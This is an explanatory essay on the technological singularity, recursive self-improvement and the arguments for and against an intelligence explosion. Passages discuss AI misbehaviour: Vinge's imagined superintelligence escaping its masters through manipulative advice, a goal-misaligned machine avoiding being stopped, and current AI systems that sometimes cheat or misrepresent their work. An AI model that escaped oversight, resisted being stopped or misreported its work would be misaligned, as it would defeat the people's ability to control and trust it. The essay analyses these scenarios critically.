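# The technological singularity as a paradox: self-improving AI and the intelligence gap between machines and humans

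## What the singularity, an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond people's ability to follow or predict it. In most versions of the idea, this intelligence is mainly artificial intelligence (AI). If people can build an AI that is better than they are at building AI, it can take over the work, and its successors can carry it further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. If the loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The usual end point is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains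 of interest.

People often use these terms interchangeably, but each describes something that could happen without the others. Engineers could run the self-improvement loop for years and gain less from each round than from the one before, without causing an explosion. An explosion could stop well short of superintelligence. Superintelligence could also, in principle, arrive after many decades of ordinary human research.

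### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) on his friend the computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The line contains nothing about thinking machines. Later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it comes right after a sentence in which he does quote von Neumann directly.

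*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1949 lecture by von Neumann on automata that build other automata. He held that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only produce automata simpler than itself. Above that level, the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "explosion" that would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

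Six years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess on what principles. His definition is still the standard starting point, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes it before giving its own account.

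*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) combined Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He also thought Good had not taken his idea far enough. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

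Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) changed the emphasis again. He described the singularity as a period rather than a moment, during which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based his argument more on a long historical trend than on any particular machine. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the old rate, the second at four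 times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years. He said that such growth would look vertical but stay finite. He also reprinted Good's famous passage, but his version ends just before the condition about docility.

### Three claims under one name

By 2007 "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, complained of people mashing three separate schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He attributed a modest core claim and a stronger claim to each school.

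The accelerating-change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological advances help produce further advances. Change therefore speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

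Vinge's school holds that there is a limit to how well we can predict the future. Humans have been the most intelligent minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and the school argues that once this stops being true, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can know what a mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after a smarter-than-human mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable.

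Good and Yudkowsky belong to the school that sees the singularity as a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence also improves the source of the next technology. The strong version of this claim is an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average. Likewise, if each gain in intelligence triggers on average more than one further gain of similar size, the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

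Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast would contradict both Vinge's strong claim, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong feedback claim, under which progress would by then have outpaced Moore's law. Evidence for one claim may also fail to support another. A century of smooth growth in computing power is good evidence for accelerating change, but it doesn't show whether an AI that improves AI would set off runaway improvement.

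Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, approached the confusion from the other side and looked for what the accounts have in common. Eden had co-edited a volume of essays on the subject in which critics answered each contributor. The conclusion was that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three components:

- **Acceleration** is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output.
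- **Discontinuity** is a turning point in history, past which people cannot foresee events. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing.
- **Superintelligence** is a mind so far beyond the human range that IQ scores stop meaning anything. It may be a machine or an enhanced human.

Yudkowsky's three claims depend on different parts of this list. The core claim of accelerating change requires only acceleration, and it could be true even if nothing ever outthinks a human being. The limit to prediction requires superintelligence and discontinuity but not acceleration, because a mind far above ours would be just as hard to foresee if it took five centuries to build. The feedback loop requires minds that surpass their human designers, and it predicts acceleration. Whether it also causes a discontinuity in history depends on how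 far and how fast the loop runs.

Discontinuity is the easiest component to doubt. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson uses one measure, the flow of energy through a system relative to its mass, to track the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines. Chaisson accepts acceleration and even superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier jumps in complexity on a cosmic scale. Eden calls this a powerful counterargument. It is powerful against the claim that the singularity would be a unique event, but it has much less force against the narrower worry that people alive at the time could not follow what was happening. Humans left the other apes far behind, even though their rise may also be an ordinary step on the cosmic scale.

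### What counts as recursive self-improvement

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from more than a decade of writing. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning that a mind uses its thinking to make better minds, which then do the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, with the process repeating. Neither definition specifies exactly what the AI changes, and people now use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different things.

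In its narrowest sense, recursive self-improvement means that a running AI program rewrites its own algorithm. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, traces this sense to Yudkowsky's writing of 2008. Current systems do not edit themselves this directly, because their abilities lie in billions of numerical weights produced by training rather than in readable source code that they could revise.

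In a wider sense, recursive self-improvement means an AI building its own successor. The AI does the research, writes the code and trains a new system, which then does the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the term this way in June 2026. Scientific American summarised the company's meaning as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input.

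In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement requires only that AI help with AI development. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes it as AI systems that "help train their successors", which would include a human researcher using a good coding assistant.

An online essay, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes a "hard" version, in which an AI edits itself, from an "easy" one, in which it builds a successor, and treats the range between them as a continuum. Its author suspects that the hard version may be impossible with neural networks. The essay also argues that an AI that builds a successor faces the same problem its own makers faced, because the new system may not share its aims, and so it might have reason to go slowly. The essay holds that an AI that edits itself avoids this danger. That conclusion seems hasty, because such an AI could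 damage its aims by mistake.

The shift from AI that assists researchers to AI that builds its own successors is gradual. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of feedback loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They point out that such loops are old. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools, which help produce the next chips. The share of the work that AI would do may be new. As AI takes over more research and development (R&D) tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

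### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can be improved with better programs, better chips and more chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three loops, which differ most in generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and anything else that makes a system better on the same hardware. The main delay is training a new leading model, which took about three months in 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues. Some improvements to an already trained model take far less time. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design work of semiconductor firms. Factories then have to adopt the new designs and make enough chips to be useful, which takes many months. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and a new factory takes years to build. AI could shorten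 all these delays.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach the software loop first, then the chip design loop, and the chip production loop last. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies hold detailed records of how their own staff do it. Much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and automating chip production requires capable robots.

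A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. It could be the most sudden kind because its feedback loop is the shortest. If that loop proved too weak to cause an explosion, the slower hardware loops could still cause one later.

How fast progress must be to count as an explosion is partly a matter of taste. Chan and colleagues require years of advances to happen in months or less. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold, and would count a case where AI takes over the research and progress speeds up greatly once, then stays at the new speed. This is a weaker claim than Good's runaway progress, so weaker evidence can support it.

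### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI, under human direction. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems can finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. They also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues, who compiled these findings, judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

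### A machine route and a biological route

The definition of superintelligence does not require a computer. Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between person and machine, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Later discussions have mostly sorted these into an AI route, which builds a new kind of mind, and a biological route, which changes or extends human brains.

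Eden thinks that confusing the machine and human versions of the singularity has done much of the damage in public debate, because writers tend to describe the machine version as a mortal threat and the human version as a triumph. Vinge guessed in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than creating it in machines, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His examples were mostly networks and interfaces, though, and hardly touched on biology.

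Kurzweil's singularity doesn't fit neatly into any one of the routes. He expected people to merge with their technology, and the nonbiological part of their intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind by the end of the century. Nearly all of such a person's thinking would happen in the machine. He still counted the result as human, so he thought that only "unenhanced biological humanity" would see a rupture, while everyone who had merged would keep up.

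## Why the singularity looks like a paradox

People call a claim paradoxical either because it contradicts itself or because it is surprising but could still be true. Critics have called the singularity paradoxical in both senses, and most of their objections come down to five puzzles, each a pair of statements that seem hard to reconcile.

None of the five puzzles shows that a singularity is impossible, but two contain a real contradiction in their strictest form. One is Vinge's limit to prediction, if it means that nobody can know anything about what comes after the singularity. The other is the demand that an AI formally prove its successor trustworthy before building it. The puzzles about understanding and about common sense each use a word in two senses. The puzzle about lesser minds designing greater ones rests on a false general principle.

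### Building something without being able to follow it

Humans would have to understand AI well enough to build a system that improves itself. Yet the singularity is by definition a point past which humans cannot follow what such systems do.

These statements are about different things. The developers of a modern AI system understand its training process. They choose the structure of a neural network, collect data, and write a procedure that measures the network's errors and slightly adjusts its numerical weights to reduce them. A computer then repeats the procedure an enormous number of times. A good programmer can read every line of the procedure, but it produces billions of weights that no person wrote, and reading it doesn't reveal which weights produce which ability. Similarly, breeders produced faster horses long before anyone knew how muscle works.

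Von Neumann gave a reason to expect such gaps in very complex systems in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that if someone can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously in words, some finite network of idealised neurons can carry it out. Von Neumann asked how long that description would have to be. Describing how to recognise a triangle is easy, but the description gets longer if it must allow for curved sides, broken outlines or mere shading. A full account of how people see that one shape resembles another might fill millions of volumes. He suspected, but did not prove, that the wiring of the visual brain might be the shortest description of what it does, in which case no simpler explanation exists.

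In the discussion afterwards, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint, whereas psychiatrists face "an alien, or enemy's, machine". A trained network falls between the two. Its developers can inspect every weight, but they have no blueprint showing what the weights are for. The puzzle doesn't depend on whether humans could ever work that out.

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) imagines an example of the gap. He thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, and pictured them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

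This answer fits the first round of self-improvement better than later ones. Once AI systems design the training process, humans may understand neither the process nor the systems it produces. That would be worse for humans, but it wouldn't be a contradiction, because humans would no longer be building the systems.

### Forecasting an event that lies beyond forecasting

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. Yet in the same essay he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". It seems odd to date an event while denying that anyone can forecast it.

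The date, however, is a forecast about the years before the wall, and it can be wrong like any other forecast. Vinge based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the computers of the time might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. The forecast is also compatible with his expectation that the event would surprise the researchers involved, just as a seismologist can expect an earthquake within thirty years and still be surprised on the day.

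Forecasts about what happens after the event need a different defence, and an example from chess provides one. The online article *Vingean reflection* discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves. But they knew how the program searched through possible sequences of moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. To predict that the stronger player will win, a spectator needs to know what the players want and how good they are, but not which moves they will make.

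The same reasoning applies to any mind smarter than the forecaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, which holds that an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

Vinge made an abstract forecast of this kind himself. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge predicted the escape without needing to say what the advice would be.

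Such forecasts depend on knowing the system's goal. This is easy in chess, because the rules define winning exactly and Deep Blue's programmers gave it that goal. A superintelligence acting in the real world might have goals that nobody chose. We could then be confident that it would achieve its goals and still know almost nothing about how people would live.

Vinge's limit on prediction is real, but it applies mainly to details, and to outcomes when the system's goals are unknown. The absolute version, that nothing about the later world is predictable, contradicts Vinge's own claim that progress will be much faster after the singularity.

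### A lesser mind designing a greater one

An intelligence explosion requires minds to repeatedly design minds more intelligent than themselves. But it seems a maker must understand whatever it makes, and so must be at least as complex as its product.

Von Neumann observed that an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the machinery to carry out that description. Each generation should therefore be simpler than the one before. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has produced complex organisms from simple ones.

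To resolve the conflict, he borrowed an idea from Alan Turing, who had proved that one fixed computing machine can imitate any other, even one twice its size, if someone supplies a description of the other machine. Von Neumann extended this from computing to construction. He imagined a reservoir full of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, and an automaton with three components:

- A **constructor** reads an instruction and builds whatever the instruction describes.
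- A **copier** makes a duplicate of any instruction.
- A **controller** has the constructor build a new machine, has the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it.

If the instruction describes these three components, the automaton builds a complete copy of itself, including the instruction. This is not circular, because the three components exist before the instruction that describes them is written. If the instruction also describes another machine, the automaton builds that too. A random change to this part of the instruction alters the additional machine but doesn't stop reproduction. Von Neumann compared such a change to a non-lethal mutation.

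The constructor can therefore build things more complex than itself, because the instructions supply the extra complexity. This refutes the general principle that products must be simpler than their makers, but it does not explain who writes the instructions. Von Neumann noted that a more complex product presumably needs longer instructions, and his proof does not show that any machine could work out the instructions for a machine more intelligent than itself.

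Evolution and machine learning show that instructions can arise without a mind that already has them. Natural selection produced the human brain through variation and survival, without a designer. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself and keeping what works. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 work of David Silver and colleagues, who used this method to reach superhuman performance in chess and Go. The programmers had to know the rules, but they didn't have to play at that level.

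Both examples show that a greater mind can come from a lesser source, but not that this can happen quickly, so they are limited evidence for an intelligence explosion. Evolution needed an immense number of trials. Games are unusually easy to learn from because each one ends with a clear and correct result, and there is no comparable measure of success for designing minds.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that today's AI is still below von Neumann's threshold, the level of complexity below which automata can only build simpler ones. By analogy, they propose that an AI must be able to form and use a sufficiently complete description of the system it is changing before it can keep improving by itself. They find that current language models have only part of this ability. In several earlier studies that they review, models that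 criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse without outside feedback. Successive models trained on earlier models' output can also lose variety and degrade, which resembles the decline von Neumann described.

Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis, and say that their theorems alone do not show that current models are below it. The hypothesis also concerns fully autonomous self-improvement. An AI may not need a complete description of itself to design and train a new system from scratch, since people built superhuman Go programs without such a description of their own brains.

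### Yampolskiy's Singularity Paradox

By definition, a superintelligence outthinks people at almost everything, yet many warnings describe it making mistakes that a child would avoid. Yampolskiy (2012) named this tension in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* and summarized it in one sentence: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense."

His example is a machine ordered to "make all people happy". Any human would take this to mean something like health, prosperity and loving relationships. The machine might kill everyone so that no unhappy people remained, give everyone a daily cocktail of drugs, or have surgeons fix permanent smiles on people's faces. It would choose whichever method was fastest or cheapest.

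Writers have used the paradox to support opposite conclusions. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, treated it as a danger and reviewed dozens of proposed remedies, from banning the research to sealing the machine off from the world. Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, used it as a reason to doubt the danger. Discussing Bostrom's story of an AI that is ordered to make paperclips and ends up consuming the Earth's productive capacity, he asked why a superintelligent system would fall into such a simple trap. Yampolskiy had already recorded a similar objection, that a superintelligence must by definition have at least as much common sense as an average person and would act accordingly.

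The last step of that objection doesn't follow. Common sense can mean knowing what people want, or it can mean acting on that knowledge. The definition of superintelligence guarantees at most the knowledge. A con artist may understand what a victim wants without wanting to provide it. Likewise, a machine whose training left it with the goal of producing smiles could predict that people would hate the surgery and go ahead anyway. It might also use that prediction to avoid being stopped.

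Eliot is right that a superintelligence would be unlikely to misunderstand a simple order. The mistake would more plausibly come earlier, when developers shape a system's goals before it can understand what they intend. Understanding their intentions later would not automatically change those goals. But this argument doesn't show that the goals will be bad. A system that aimed to do what people mean would get better at it as it became more intelligent. Yampolskiy thought that a machine with a lasting desire to treat humanity well would very likely solve the problem, but added that nobody knew how to build one.

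Some AI researchers worry only about machines' lack of intelligence. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that any threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these endanger individuals but not humanity. But real systems can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system could be dangerous because of both its strengths and its lack of common sense. It would not be paradoxical, because it would not yet be a superintelligence.

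### Trusting a successor: the Löbian obstacle

An AI cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, but it still has to decide whether to build one. The chess example suggests that it should judge the successor's design rather than its individual actions. A theorem of logic makes this difficult for an AI that relies on formal proof.

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. To see the difficulty with such machines, suppose an AI uses a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same safety rule and also uses T.

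1. The AI cannot list the successor's future actions, so it cannot check them one by one.
2. It can prove that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the actions will really be safe, it needs a further principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this principle. T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that T can already prove outright.
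5. The AI could therefore approve only actions that it had proved safe individually, which step 1 rules out.

A special case shows why the theorem is plausible. Let P be the false statement "0 = 1". Then "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words, that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

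The general proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it can also prove that it has proved L, and the two together yield a proof of P. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". If T also contains the principle "if T proves P, then P", it can prove "if T proves L, then P", which is L itself. T therefore proves L, and so it proves P. Because this works for any P, a system that contained the principle for every statement could prove anything, including 0 = 1.

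Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI in 2013. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard calls it the Löbian obstacle and explains that each agent can prove its successor's logical system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. A chain of such agents would reason with weaker and weaker logic, the opposite of what self-improvement requires. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver pointed out that the difficulty also arises for a single machine that edits its own code, because it cannot affirm that even its existing reasoning is sound. One remedy he considered is to let the new agent supply proofs but not act.

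Other remedies change the logic, including one that Weaver proposed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent, then presents two that avoid the obstacle. The obstacle therefore depends on particular rules of reasoning, which trust does not always require.

An AI that accepts strong evidence instead of proof doesn't need the principle in step 3. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents, which choose whatever they expect to turn out best, would see no advantage in modifying themselves, but these proofs need strong assumptions. In one, the agent fixes all its future choices in a single calculation, which avoids the problem of trusting an unpredictable successor.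 In another, they concede that trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Engineers have mostly replaced proof with testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, the system picks an existing agent, which studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower, because it may lead to better versions later. After 80 rounds, the share of software problems solved on the SWE-bench benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents never changed the underlying language model or the procedure for choosing which agent to modify. *Hyperagents* (2026) extended the approach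 so that agents can also revise the procedure that generates improvements.

If a self-improving system tests enough changes, some will score well by luck. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. If the limit is 5%, the first test might be allowed a 2.5% chance of this error, the next 1.25%, and so on, so that the sum never passes 5%. Stricter tests also reject more real improvements. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that a better test score is not enough if the range of designs the agent can reach keeps growing relative to the data available for testing them.

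Proof is still useful for programs that modify themselves. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that such programs should attach proofs to their modifications, showing that chosen properties of the system will survive. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because proving that a new program has one particular property requires much less than endorsing everything the program will ever prove.

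The contradiction therefore arises only for an AI that acts solely on proof and requires both a successor with logic as strong as its own and a general guarantee that the successor's proofs are sound. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on such an AI. The theorem does not apply to a system that tests its successors, but the system must still judge whether successors that behave well on the tests will also behave well in situations the tests did not cover.

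## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Evolution and self-play show that something less intelligent can produce something more intelligent. The argument for an intelligence explosion has a stronger conclusion, that once one machine surpasses its makers, a rapid series of better machines will follow.

An early form of the argument appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to then advance explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before, and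 guessed that this would happen in 1978.

In the better-known 1965 version, Good went straight from a machine that outdoes people at designing machines to an intelligence explosion. But a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If the machine designs better than people, it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

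The argument still has two weak points. Good compared the machine with any single person, but whole research communities build AI. A machine that outperformed every individual researcher might still do worse than all of them together, unless people ran many copies of it. The argument also has no premise about how large each improvement is. If each is half the size of the one before, the machines keep getting better forever but never pass a fixed level.

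### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which step they rejected. He therefore split the argument into three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (the equivalence premise).
2. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (the extension premise).
3. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (the amplification premise).

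Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest. The condition doesn't make the argument trivially true, because if machines became unable to design better machines, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater.

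Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. On these readings, the premises imply that superintelligence will arrive, but not that years of progress will happen in months. To argue for greater speed, he added that AI above human level would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. In 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

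### Can people build human-level AI?

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that every organ of the body seems to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and the brain is probably no exception. He adds that people will eventually be able to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be human-level AI.

He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. But in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, he gave this argument a secondary role. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it hardly ever appeared in the universe, we would still find ourselves in one of the rare places where it did, because only those places would have observers.

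Other philosophers have attacked the premise directly. Roger Penrose argued that no computer can do everything the brain does, and John Searle argued that a perfect imitation of a mind's behaviour might understand nothing. Chalmers replied to Penrose that the premise only requires an artificial system, which could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. He set aside Searle's objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

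More recent critics tend to accept this premise and attack the later ones. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claims about what would follow.

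### Is intelligence one quantity?

All three premises assume that it makes sense to compare the intelligence of different systems. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which is far beyond human memory. Kelly thinks of each mind as a bundle of many abilities. Engineers have to trade some abilities off against others, so he doubts that one machine could be best at everything. He expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind that differ from ours without being superior.

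Chalmers had already restated the argument without a general measure of intelligence. His version needs one ability such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming might be such an ability. The argument also needs a link between this ability and others that people care about, such as scientific research. The link can be indirect, since a system that excels at programming need not be good at chemistry if it can build another system that is.

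This answers the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it leaves open how many abilities would improve together. Machines might keep getting better at programming but remain poor diplomats. Kelly's point about trade-offs is less damaging, because a collection of specialised machines could outdo people at everything even if no single machine did. He notes that this has already happened with physical strength and speed. His list of possible minds even includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

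### From human level to above it

Chalmers bases the extension premise on an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction isn't one, because nobody knows how to reliably have children who are geniuses. Brain simulation may not be one either, because a more accurate simulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. But if machine learning produced human-level AI, people could probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training soon afterwards.

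Walsh doubts that anything special happens at the human level. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroach to mouse to human, and science has repeatedly shown that people are less special than they believed. Advocates reply that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this reply assumes what they need to prove, that humans are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion.

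Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, went through Walsh's arguments one by one. He defended the human threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything that any computer can. This defence is weak because, as Chalmers observed in answer to a different critic, mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so knowing something's class tells us little about how intelligent it is.

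A better reply is that humans happen to be the ones designing AI, so the human level is roughly where machines could take over from their designers. The argument doesn't require the human level to be special in any other way. Chalmers allows that the process could start lower, with a system less intelligent than people overall but good at improving itself.

Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but people had put much effort into improving the learning algorithms, which had not improved themselves. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

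Walsh was right that skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at improving AI, and Yampolskiy thought this was probably Walsh's strongest objection. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. But the explosion is supposed to produce superintelligence, so the definition can't explain how the process gets that far. The objection is weaker now because AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and developers can train them for it as they do for other tasks.

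### Brains, bodies and civilisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions. In his view, a brain with much greater capacity in the same civilisation would not suddenly solve problems that the civilisation cannot. Civilisation does improve itself, but gradually, through the work of billions of people.

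Yudkowsky answered the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, pointing to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Surroundings matter, but no upbringing turns a chimpanzee into a scientist, so the brain must account for much of the difference. Human brains also turned out to be useful far outside the conditions in which they evolved.

Chalmers had answered a similar objection in 2012 by arguing that if intelligence depends on a body and a culture, developers can give AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems. Current language models already learn from a large part of human culture in written form. Chollet's argument is stronger as a claim about speed. An AI may absorb existing knowledge quickly, but new knowledge often comes from experiments, factories and other people, which don't speed up just because the AI thinks faster.

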